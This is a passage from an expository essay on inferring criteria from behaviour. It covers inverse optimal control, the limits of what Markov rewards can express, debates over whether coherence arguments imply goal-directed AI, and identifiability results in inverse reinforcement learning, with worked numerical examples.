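Integrating both sides shows that, when $q = p^2 - 2p$, any control that brings $x$ from $x_0$ to zero has a total cost of $p x_0^2 + \int (u+px)^2\,dt$. The integral is smallest when $u = -px$, so that is the best law for this $q$. For $p = 1.5$, $q = 2.25 - 3 = -0.75$. A negative $q$ rewards being off target, so $u = -1.5x$ is only the best of the laws that bring the error to zero. A controller that let the error grow without limit could make the total cost arbitrarily negative. If $q$ is zero or positive, the best stabilising law is $u = -px$ with $p = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, which is at least 2, so the gain of 1.5 is too low to be optimal for any such cost.

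Comparing the two laws from a starting error of 1 makes the failure less mysterious.

| Law | Total squared error, $\int x^2 dt$ | Total squared effort, $\int u^2 dt$ | Total squared speed, $\int (dx/dt)^2 dt$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -1.5x$ | 1 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| $u = -2x$ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gentler control law leaves the system off target for longer. It also uses more effort in total, because it has to keep counteracting the system's tendency to move away from the target. Since both error and effort are higher, no positive weights on them can make this law optimal.

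Kalman proved a general test: a stable law is optimal for some cost in his class if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how feedback changes the system's sensitivity to variations in its components, and a value above 1 means that feedback reduces it. For $u = -1.5x$, the value at frequency $\omega$ is

$$\left| 1 + \frac{1.5}{i\omega - 1} \right| = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + 0.25}{\omega^2 + 1}},$$

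which is 0.5 at zero frequency and below 1 at every other. The law $u = -2x$ scores exactly 1 at all frequencies and just passes.

The result changes if the cost may also contain a cross term, a multiple of $xu$. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, showed that every linear system whose control depends only on the current state is then optimal for some quadratic cost. For the example, the cost $(u+x)^2 + 0.25x^2$ works. Multiplied out, it is $u^2 + 2xu + 1.25x^2$, and

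$$(u+x)^2 + 0.25x^2 = (u + 1.5x)^2 - \frac{d}{dt}\left(0.5x^2\right).$$

From $x = 1$, any control that brings the error to zero has a total cost of $0.5 + \int (u+1.5x)^2\,dt$, and every other control has an infinite cost. The minimum is 0.5, and $u = -1.5x$ achieves it. The table's figures give the same total, $0.25 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.5$, while $u = -2x$ costs $0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.625$.

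An engineer with fragile cargo might well choose this cost before designing any controller, because $u + x$ is the speed $dx/dt$ and the cost therefore penalises both being off target and moving fast. But cross terms also allow costs that nobody would choose. For any $k$, the cost $(u+kx)^2$ is zero exactly when the controller obeys $u = -kx$. This is the 1-or-0 construction in engineering form, and it makes even $u = x$ optimal, although that law doubles the rate at which the system runs away. Kreindler and Jameson also included costs on the derivatives of the control, which extend the result to sufficiently smooth linear controllers with internal memory. Several costs can make the same law optimal, as the two costs with cross terms do here, and Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out when this happens for two such costs.

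If a quadratic cost may include cross terms, an engineer who is told that a controller is optimal for some quadratic cost learns only that the controller is linear. If cross terms are not allowed, she also learns something about how the controller copes with variations in its components.

### Tasks that no reward can express

The 1-or-0 construction starts with a behaviour and finds a reward for it. Designers instead start with a task and look for a reward, and they can run into a limit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a thought experiment in which a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. The rewards are Markov, meaning they depend on the current situation and action, not on earlier history.

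Alice's task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of individual runs, and the rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward can express some of the tasks. This is easy to check by hand for the task "act differently in these two states", where it doesn't matter which action is taken in which state.

A shopkeeper's robot visits the front door and the back door every evening, and it can lock each one or leave it open. The shopkeeper wants exactly one door open and doesn't mind which. A Markov reward at each door can depend on what the robot does there but not on what it did at the other door. Because the robot reaches both doors whatever it does, the value of a policy is a front-door part plus a back-door part. Write $V_{LO}$ for the value of locking the front and leaving the back open, and so on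 for the other combinations. Then

$$V_{LO} + V_{OL} = V_{LL} + V_{OO},$$

since both sides add up the same four parts. If the two acceptable policies both have the highest value, $M$, the left side is $2M$. Neither policy on the right can exceed $M$, so both must equal $M$ as well. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes it optimal to lock both doors or to leave both open.

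Abel and colleagues also consider a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. This doesn't help the shopkeeper, because the left side of the equation would have to be larger than the right. It does help with the task of locking at least one door, where a reward of 1 per locked door gives the three acceptable policies values of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. If the three had to tie for the best, the equation would again force the fourth to tie with them.

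This is consistent with the 1-or-0 construction, which shows that every behaviour maximises some reward, not that every standard for judging behaviour corresponds to one. Someone who watches the robot lock the front and leave the back open every evening can easily find a reward for which that policy is optimal. But that reward scores the mirror-image policy lower, and the shopkeeper likes both policies equally, so it is not the shopkeeper's criterion.

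The limit also depends on how much the state contains. If the robot's state at the back door includes what it did at the front, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite captures the task. Abel and colleagues mention history-based rewards, but doubt that they are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length. For Markov rewards, they give algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and environment, and construct one if it does.

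Identifying a task with its optimal policy can leave out differences that matter. In a small grid world with a goal square and a fire square, the optimal policy is to go straight to the goal. That description does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that waits harmlessly at the start. The person setting the task may care a great deal about the difference, especially while the agent is still learning.

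*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples but not a full account of which tasks Markovian rewards can express. The paper examines tasks with several objectives, tasks that depend on an attitude to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an instruction to keep a way back to the start is modal because an agent can satisfy it without ever going back.

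### Whether coherence implies goals

AI researchers also disagree about which criteria to allow when they debate coherence arguments, which aim to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose something it values. Suppose a collector prefers a green stamp to a red one, a blue to a green and a red to a blue, and will pay a penny for any swap she prefers. If she starts with the red stamp, she can pay to swap it for the green, then the blue, then the red again, which leaves her with her original stamp and three pennies less.

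Cases like this led some people to expect that highly intelligent agents will maximise expected utility. Such an agent acts as if it assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Some then argued that advanced AI will pursue goals consistently and effectively, and will be dangerous if its goals differ from ours.

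Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that maximising a utility function does not imply having goals. If a utility function can depend on whole histories, it can assign 1 to whatever the agent does after each history and 0 to everything else, so every agent maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the objection with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This does not show that the airline exploited an inconsistency in her preferences, because she may have wanted to spend some time in Paris.

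A robot can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. If its motors follow a random number generator, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes fits its behaviour perfectly. If the robot breaks down, a function that includes the breakdown fits just as well. A goal-directed robot that tried to twitch as often as possible over the next century would also maximise a utility function, but it would behave quite differently, because it would have reason to secure electricity and spare parts.

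Shah's objection succeeds against anyone who argues from expected utility alone. It requires that utility can depend on histories, just as Kreindler and Jameson's result requires cross terms. If utility may depend only on the stamp and the money the collector has at the end, and more money is better, no utility function makes her three trades optimal, because she could have kept the red stamp and the threepence. Coherence then excludes some behaviour, but only because of the assumption that only final outcomes matter to the agent, which has to be defended separately.

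Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter even if it rules nothing out, because it can make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that a system may be incoherent inside even when an observer can rationalise its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, adds morning classes for another $2, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The membership now costs $6 a week, including $1 for morning classes that an evening-only member cannot attend. Some utility function makes that sequence optimal. But if the program actually prefers having money to wasting it, and weighs its preferences inconsistently from one offer to the next, then both the program and the people who built it have a reason to change it.

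Critics may doubt that preferences exist apart from behaviour. Grace answers with the example of two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but anyone who knew what the couples wanted would expect the second car to drive off eventually.

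Grace then argues that removing inconsistencies will usually make a system more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a figure such as twelve, and is much less likely to start caring about one exact sequence of trades. An agent that sometimes works for a result and sometimes against it also achieves less than one that does either consistently. Grace presents these claims as hypotheses, and they are plausible. She admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

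Her second reply is a good one because it points out that the 1-or-0 function leaves out the mechanism that produces the behaviour. But it only applies to systems that already have something like preferences. In the discussion under Grace's essay, Shah answered that this was the step he had doubted. He accepts that an agent that cares about things has reason to become more consistent, but denies that intelligence alone implies that it cares about anything. Grace proposed separating systems that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least sometimes, from systems that strongly have them and pursue outcomes consistently. The two then largely agreed that coherence could push a system from weak goals to strong ones, but that the weak goals need another explanation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that any history of behaviour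 is consistent with coherence, but that there may still be some pressure towards it.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thinks this agreement is premature. He argues that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. If utility is defined by behaviour, every agent maximises it, and if it is defined by internal features, someone has to specify which ones. Grace appeals instead to a tendency to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is behaviour again. Ngo compares utility to health points in computer games. Health points are related to real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but it is unclear what those theorems would imply about real people. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that arguments showing that a rational doctor should triage patients as if they had health points would be a major advance, even if terms like "damage"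 stayed vague. Ngo agreed that this would be valuable if it helped doctors set priorities. But he worried that a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would find it harder to understand what makes a liver healthy at the level of cells, tissues and metabolism.

Utility may help to predict which outcomes an agent will bring about without describing anything in its workings. Ngo's objection does not refute Grace's claim, since two agents that behave alike can differ internally even if nobody has a theory of the difference. But Grace cannot use the theorems as evidence until somebody connects their terms to a real mechanism.

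The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the argument earlier, at the theorems. In *there are no coherence theorems*, he denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose something worse than an available alternative by their own preferences. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, only establishes that preferences fit an expected-utility function if and only if they satisfy four conditions. It does not address what happens to agents that violate them. (The complete class theorem does concern such losses, but it assumes two of the conditions from the start.)

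Thornley focuses on completeness, the condition that for any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, even if a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. Instead she has a preferential gap, and no single number for each option can represent her attitude.

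A trader might try to exploit the gap in her preferences. He offers her the egg with a dollar, and she passes it up for a later choice between the album and the egg without the dollar. If she then takes the plain egg, she has given up a dollar for nothing. But she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, so she takes the album. Thornley argues that an agent who knows which trades are coming and plans ahead can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences. If so, an agent can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. Whether real systems would follow this rule is an empirical question, but a defender of the coherence argument now has to show that they wouldn't.

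Shah's claim that every agent maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's description of agents that maximise none, because Shah's claim is about choices and Thornley's is about preferences. For every choice the collector of eggs and albums makes, an observer can assign 1 to what she takes and 0 to what she leaves. This function reproduces her choices but not her preferences, because it ranks what she took above what she left even when she had no preference between them.

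The missing assumption, that outcomes matter to the system, could come from training. If developers reward a system for results it reaches after many steps, policies that go round in circles score badly, and training tends to remove them. That is a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour from systems trained this way. It depends on the training signal, so it doesn't apply to a robot connected to a random number generator, although that robot also maximises a utility function.

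### A criterion that behaviour cannot fail

Suppose a driving examiner writes the marking criteria while watching the candidate drive, and awards a mark for whatever the candidate does, whether that is stopping at a red light or hitting the kerb. Every candidate gets full marks. The marks are correct by those criteria, but they don't show who drives well, because the examiner could have filled in the total before the test began.

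A criterion fitted to a system's behaviour rates that behaviour as optimal whatever the system does, so the score cannot count for or against the behaviour. The criterion also cannot identify mistakes, because a mistake is possible only if the behaviour can fail to meet the standard. An observer who wants to rank two systems has to choose one criterion for both, since each is perfect by its own fitted criterion.

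The 1-or-0 criterion does not help with prediction either. The function $r_\pi$ contains the same information as the policy $\pi$, so an observer must already know what the system will do in a new situation to work out which action the criterion rewards there.

This defect comes from how someone chose the criterion, not from the formula itself. If an engineer fits $(u+x)^2 + 0.25x^2$ to a controller after watching it, the controller is guaranteed a perfect score, so the score doesn't show that it performs well. If she chose the same criterion beforehand because the cargo was fragile, the controller could have failed, as $u = -2x$ does, so the same score is informative.

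An observer can also fit a criterion to part of the behaviour and test it on the rest. An examiner who wrote the sheet during the first ten minutes and then left it unchanged could find that the candidate later drove differently. This test requires the criterion to cover situations the observer has not yet seen. The 1-or-0 reward gives no guidance for those situations, and it can be extended to them in many ways that agree on everything seen so far.

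Wittgenstein discussed a closely related problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers fit the instruction if it means "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". In section 201, Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox that a rule cannot determine any course of action, because every course of action accords with it under some interpretation. He adds that every action would also conflict with the rule under some interpretation, so there would be neither accord nor conflict.

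Wittgenstein replies that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. It assumes that a person always needs an interpretation to get from a rule to an action, and each interpretation then needs another to explain how to apply it. He argues that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. The teacher doesn't need a further rule to reject 1004. Teaching people to add includes correcting them, and someone who could never be corrected would not be adding.

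This reply helps most where people correct the robot's behaviour. A shopkeeper who sends the robot back to lock a door is using a criterion that the robot can fail, even if she has never written it down and no Markov reward could express it. Nobody corrects a robot's random twitching, so an observer who calls it optimal can appeal only to a function fitted to the twitching itself.

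## How far behaviour can reveal the criterion behind it

Much behaviour comes from something that ranks the alternatives, and an observer may want to know what it is. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to calculate this criterion from the behaviour. Like Kalman's inverse problem for control laws, it starts from a policy, assumes the policy is optimal, and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposes using it to teach machines skilled behaviour from demonstrations and to find out which reward a natural system is optimising.

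An observer who only wants to imitate an agent in its present surroundings can copy its policy and ignore the reward, but the reward matters when the surroundings change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, compare this with the economist Robert Lucas's critique of economic models. People's decision rules suit their circumstances, so when a government changes those circumstances, people change their decision rules too, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour no longer predicts what they do.

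Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and found that it is large, which they call degeneracy. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies tie under it. Zero reward would therefore still fit perfectly after an observer had watched a chess program win a thousand games. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace the point to Russell in 1998 and to Ng and Russell.

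To get a single answer, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, whose margin is zero. But the behaviour does not show how wide the margin is. A commuter who slightly prefers the canal path to the road takes it every day, and so does one who hates the road. An observer using the widest-margin rule would conclude that both hate the road.

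### Different rewards, same behaviour

Most observers would dismiss the zero reward at once. Other rewards that fit the same behaviour look perfectly sensible and still disagree with each other. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a large family of them. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

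$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$. Over a run, the added terms cancel. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, the second subtracts the same amount after discounting, and so on, until only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This remainder depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not control, so every policy keeps its rank. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

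Suppose an agent in state A can stay there or go to state B, where it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. The reward for either staying in A or going to B is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Shaping the reward with a potential of 5 at A and 0 at B changes the reward for going to $0.9 \times 0 - 5 = -5$ and the reward for staying to $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
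|---|---|---|
| Staying at A, per step | 0 | −0.5 |
| Going from A to B | 0 | −5 |
| Being at B, per step | 1 | 1 |
| Return from going at once | 9 | 4 |
| Return from staying for ever | 0 | −5 |

Going to B beats staying for ever by 9 in both columns, even though the first reward attaches no penalty to the journey and the second attaches a large one. Someone who only sees the agent leave for B therefore cannot tell which reward it has.

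The two agents' preferences diverge if the environment changes so that "go" leads back to A, while the reward for each state and action stays the same. The first agent is now indifferent, because every action available to it gives a reward of 0. The second agent does better by staying, which gives −0.5 per step, than by going, which gives −5.

The result depends on how the observer recorded the reward. Under the shaping formula, a move from A back to A gives −0.5 whichever action produced it, so an observer who recalculated the shaping for the new environment would find the second agent indifferent too. Shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment if the reward depends on where the agent actually ends up, but not if someone records a single number for "going from A", because that number was calculated for the old destination.

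### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom remains when an agent is soft-optimal. Such an agent gives more away than an optimal one, because its probabilities show how strongly it favours an action as well as which action it favours. If it takes tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, the value of tea exceeds that of coffee by about one unit of temperature. They assume that the observer knows the temperature $\tau$, the discount factor, the complete policy $\pi$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of each next state. Even so, for any function $v$ from states to numbers, exactly one reward makes $\pi$ soft-optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

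$$r(s,a) = \tau \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

The observer can choose $v$ freely. Counting shows why. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies three independent probabilities per state, or 30 in all, since the fourth follows from the other three. This leaves 10 numbers undetermined, one for each state. (A reward extracted from a language model's probabilities also needs some convention to fix such a free part.)

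The observer cannot separate the immediate reward from the value of what comes later, $v$. A man who swims in a cold lake every morning may enjoy the water, or he may put up with it for the hot breakfast in the café afterwards. Some popular inference methods resolve this ambiguity implicitly. Cao and colleagues point out that methods based on maximum entropy often treat $v$ as constant, which assumes that the agent is myopic and would imply that the swimmer enjoys the water.

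An observer could learn more about the swimmer's goal by watching what the swimmer does when the café is closed. Cao and colleagues prove that this kind of evidence can be enough. If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. Behaviour cannot reveal the constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change how policies rank.

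The example with A and B shows how a second discount factor helps tell the original reward from the shaped one. Suppose the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1 and has no choices to make at B. At a discount factor of 0.9, it goes to B 61% of the time it has the choice, under either reward. A more impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.5, goes 55% of the time under the original reward but less than 5% of the time under the shaped one, because the benefits of B no longer make up for the penalty for going there.

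*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives "sufficiently different" an exact meaning in terms of shaping. The two policies cannot identify the original reward if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same shaped reward. A second lake with an equally good café, for instance, adds no information. Environments that differ only slightly are also a problem in practice, because policies estimated from a limited number of choices contain errors, and small errors in the policies then become large errors in the inferred reward.

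The theorem also assumes that both agents assign the same reward to the same action in the same state. This isn't guaranteed when the environment changes. If someone buys a lottery ticket for the chance of winning, her expected reward from buying it changes with the odds, even though her tastes stay the same.

A known deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. On the last step before the deadline, only immediate rewards and any known final reward matter, and each earlier step adds one more reward to consider. As the deadline approaches, the observer therefore sees the agent solve a series of problems with shorter and shorter futures. Cao and colleagues, extending earlier work by Kim and others, give conditions under which the agent's choices identify a reward that stays the same over time, again up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of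 steps, and its actions must lead to sufficiently varied patterns of visits.

The condition on reaching states excludes some ordinary cases. One is a night porter whose states strictly alternate between day and night. At a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to every daytime reward and subtracting 10 from every night-time reward leaves all his choices unchanged, because $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$ and he cannot skip a night. His behaviour therefore cannot reveal whether he likes his days better than his nights.

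### When the observer sets the tasks

An observer who can choose the agent's circumstances can learn more about its criterion than one who cannot. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a person who has the same reward, unknown to the observer, across many tasks. Each task adds a known reward, and the person acts optimally for the sum. In their driving example, a task might reward parallel parking, while the driver's own reward includes consideration for others, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

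If the observer may choose the tasks, the method is a binary search:

1. Choose a reference state and set its reward to 0. From every other state, the person can either stay or move to the reference state for good.
2. Add a known bonus or penalty for staying, and see what the person does.
3. If she stays, her own reward for that state plus the addition is at least 0. If she leaves, it is at most 0.
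4. Change the addition to the midpoint of the range that remains, and repeat.

Suppose an agent's reward for a state is 0.3, and an observer knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. If the observer adds no penalty, the agent stays, so the reward is at least 0. The agent leaves when the penalty is 0.5 and stays when it is 0.25, so the reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward to within 0.01 for any number of states, because each demonstration is a complete policy and tests all the states at once. The known additions to the reward also provide a unit of measurement, as prices do when an economist asks how much someone would pay to keep a park.

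Few observers have this much control. When an adversary may choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues cannot guarantee that the reward will be identified, because the same task might come up every day and reveal nothing new after the first. They can still limit the number of mistakes an assistant makes when acting for the person. The assistant keeps a region of candidate rewards and acts optimally for the one at its centre. When its policy is worse than the person's by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$, she demonstrates what she would have done, and the assistant discards about half of the region. If the reward has $d$ unknown numbers, the total number of such mistakes grows no faster than $d^2 \log(d/\varepsilon)$, whatever tasks the adversary chooses. The assistant can therefore come to serve the person well without ever learning her reward. Like the binary search, this guarantee requires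 her demonstrations to be optimal.

### Judgements instead of choices

An observer can learn about a criterion from behaviour, from people's judgements of which of two runs is better, or from exact scores. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the criterion in a fixed environment, given an unlimited amount of that evidence.

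| Evidence | What it leaves open about the reward |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A soft-optimal policy | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the chance outcomes of an action |
| Exact returns of complete runs | Shaping with a potential of 0 at the start, and rewards that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards that no run can reach |
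| Noisy comparisons of parts of runs | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of runs | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

People who make mistakes can be more informative than people who don't. The noisy judges in the table are more likely to err when two runs are close in value, and their errors follow an exact formula. If such a judge prefers one run to another 73% of the time and to a third 95% of the time, the second gap in value is about three times the first. An error-free judge would prefer the first run every time either way, which reveals only the order. Error-free comparisons may therefore be insufficient for finding an optimal policy when chance is involved. For example, a travel agent who knows that someone ranks the beach above the hills and the hills above staying at home still can't tell whether she would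 swap the hills for an even chance of the beach or home. Noisy judgments lose their advantage if real errors follow some other pattern, and using them requires asking about the same pair many times.

Skalse and colleagues add that ambiguity only matters if it affects what the observer wants to do. Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, because every reward they leave open has the same optimal policies as the true one. But this guarantee can fail completely in a new environment. Suppose a lottery ticket wins 1% of the time and an observer has learned that buying one has an expected reward of 1. The reward could be 100 for winning and 0 for losing, or 1 for either result. If the chance of winning rose to 2%, the expected reward would be 2 in the first case and still 1 in the second. If rewards can be negative, the new expected reward could be any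 number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that depend on the outcome. Wherever the chances of each outcome differ between two environments, evidence that fixes only the expected rewards in the first does not limit the expected rewards in the second.

### When nobody knows how rational the agent is

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent gets from rewards to choices. Skalse and colleagues concede that people are rarely optimal or soft-optimal, and the wrong assumption can lead an observer to the wrong reward. Suppose moving from A to B gives a reward of -2, staying at A gives 0, and each later step at B gives 1. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 stays at A, because moving would be worth $-2 + 1 = -1$. An observer who knows the rewards for both actions at A but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that B gives at most 0.22 per step,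 since a higher reward would have made moving worthwhile. This error is systematic, so it doesn't cancel out over many choices as random errors tend to. The agent stays at A every time, and further observation there only makes the observer more confident.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to infer both its reward and its rationality. For example, a woman who waters her tomato plants every evening may want them to live and know how to look after them. She may want them dead and always choose the worst way to kill them. Or she may want nothing in particular and water them out of habit.

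To make this exact, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two things, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blunders. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Several pairs that nobody would accept as a description of a person always fit:

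- A planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero. This is the creature of habit.
- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the 1-or-0 reward built from $\pi$.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that 1-or-0 reward.

Every pair also has an opposite. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ applied to $R$. If $p$ maximises, $-p$ minimises, and a perfect maximiser of $R$ behaves exactly like a perfect minimiser of $-R$. (Scores of how goal-directed a system is can have the same symmetry. Under the measure that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose, a policy that minimises a utility function can score as high as one that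 maximises it.)

New environments, which helped with the swimmer, don't help here. If the woman moves house and gets a garden that needs draining instead of watering, the skilled plant-lover drains it, and so does the thoroughly incompetent plant-killer. A neighbour who looks after the garden while she is away will either save the tomatoes or destroy them, depending on which pair he believes. To quantify this risk, Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and others that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

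Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of its shortest program, as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only a short piece of program, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest description.
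2. A short piece of program can turn the policy into any of the three unacceptable pairs. They are therefore all close to the minimum length.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and a reward takes very little program. The intended pair and its opposite are therefore about equally long.
4. The intended pair is much longer than the minimum. It contains a judgement about which of the person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are, and the policy doesn't include that information.

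They prove the first three steps for programming languages in which the basic operations, such as picking the highest number or reversing a sign, are short. The fourth is a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full description of a person would have to quantify this bias for each kind of purchase and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that thousands of years of attempts have not produced a simple rule for making them. If the intended pair were only 20 bits longer than an unacceptable one, a prior that halves the weight with every extra bit would make the intended pair about a million times less probable.

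The restriction on languages is a gap, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A language could be designed to give the intended pair the shortest code. Leike and Hutter met the same difficulty with universal priors. But this gap does little to help a defender of simplicity, because choosing such a language requires already knowing which pair is intended.

The fourth step is easier to dispute. If a brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and the intended pair would then be about as short as its rivals. Physicists could likewise describe the history of the universe either by laws and initial conditions or by a "law" that ignores the initial conditions and lists everything that happens, yet few of them conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws. This reply is plausible for creatures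 with a simple design but weaker for people, because it is far from clear that the brain separates wants from mistakes in the way people do in conversation. Even if the reply succeeds, the unacceptable pairs would only lose their advantage in simplicity. By the third step, simplicity would still not distinguish the plant-lover from the plant-killer.

Knowing more about the brain would not automatically reveal the criterion. In an online discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless one also had a function that turned a snapshot of the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a model would add evidence that the policy lacks, such as whether the woman imagines ripe tomatoes before she picks up the watering can. But the observer would still need a reason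 to count what she imagines as what she wants.

Another possible solution is to treat apparent mistakes as the result of making the best use of limited time, memory and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this might explain many biases in principle. But they consider the approach extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

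Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and are not learned from observation. One example might be that people usually succeed at simple everyday tasks, which would make the plant-killer very unlikely. They hope that, given a few such assumptions, data could supply the rest. They compare their result to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. The comparison is loose, because whether the woman wants her tomatoes to live is itself a question about what is.

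*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* goes further by claiming that the choice of principle for identifying meaningful goals is arbitrary. Abel, Barreto and their co-authors note that an observer needs such a principle because a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets 20°C as having the goal of setting 20°C. They argue for the claim philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work. The results on inverse reinforcement learning support the need for a principle, but they do not show that all principles are equally good. The assumption that a man running after a bus wants to catch it may be true, even if nothing he does could prove it to an observer who began with no assumptions about him.

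## What could make one unstated criterion the right one

Someone who assumes that a man running after a bus wants to catch it is claiming that some fact about the man makes catching the bus the right criterion for his behaviour. Fitting the criterion is not enough, because his behaviour also fits the criterion of getting some exercise. When nobody has stated a criterion, four kinds of fact might make one right: what the system's maker intended, which of its effects selection favoured, what the system itself represents and compares, and which criterion best predicts its behaviour.

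Three cases help to test these proposals. The first is a jammed household thermostat that always sends the boiler a target of 20 degrees, whatever temperature anyone asks for. The boiler's own controller then heats the room to that target. The second is a heart, which pumps blood. The third is the chess program that learned to predict club players' moves, a neural network that its programmers hope to sell as a practice partner.

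### What the maker intended

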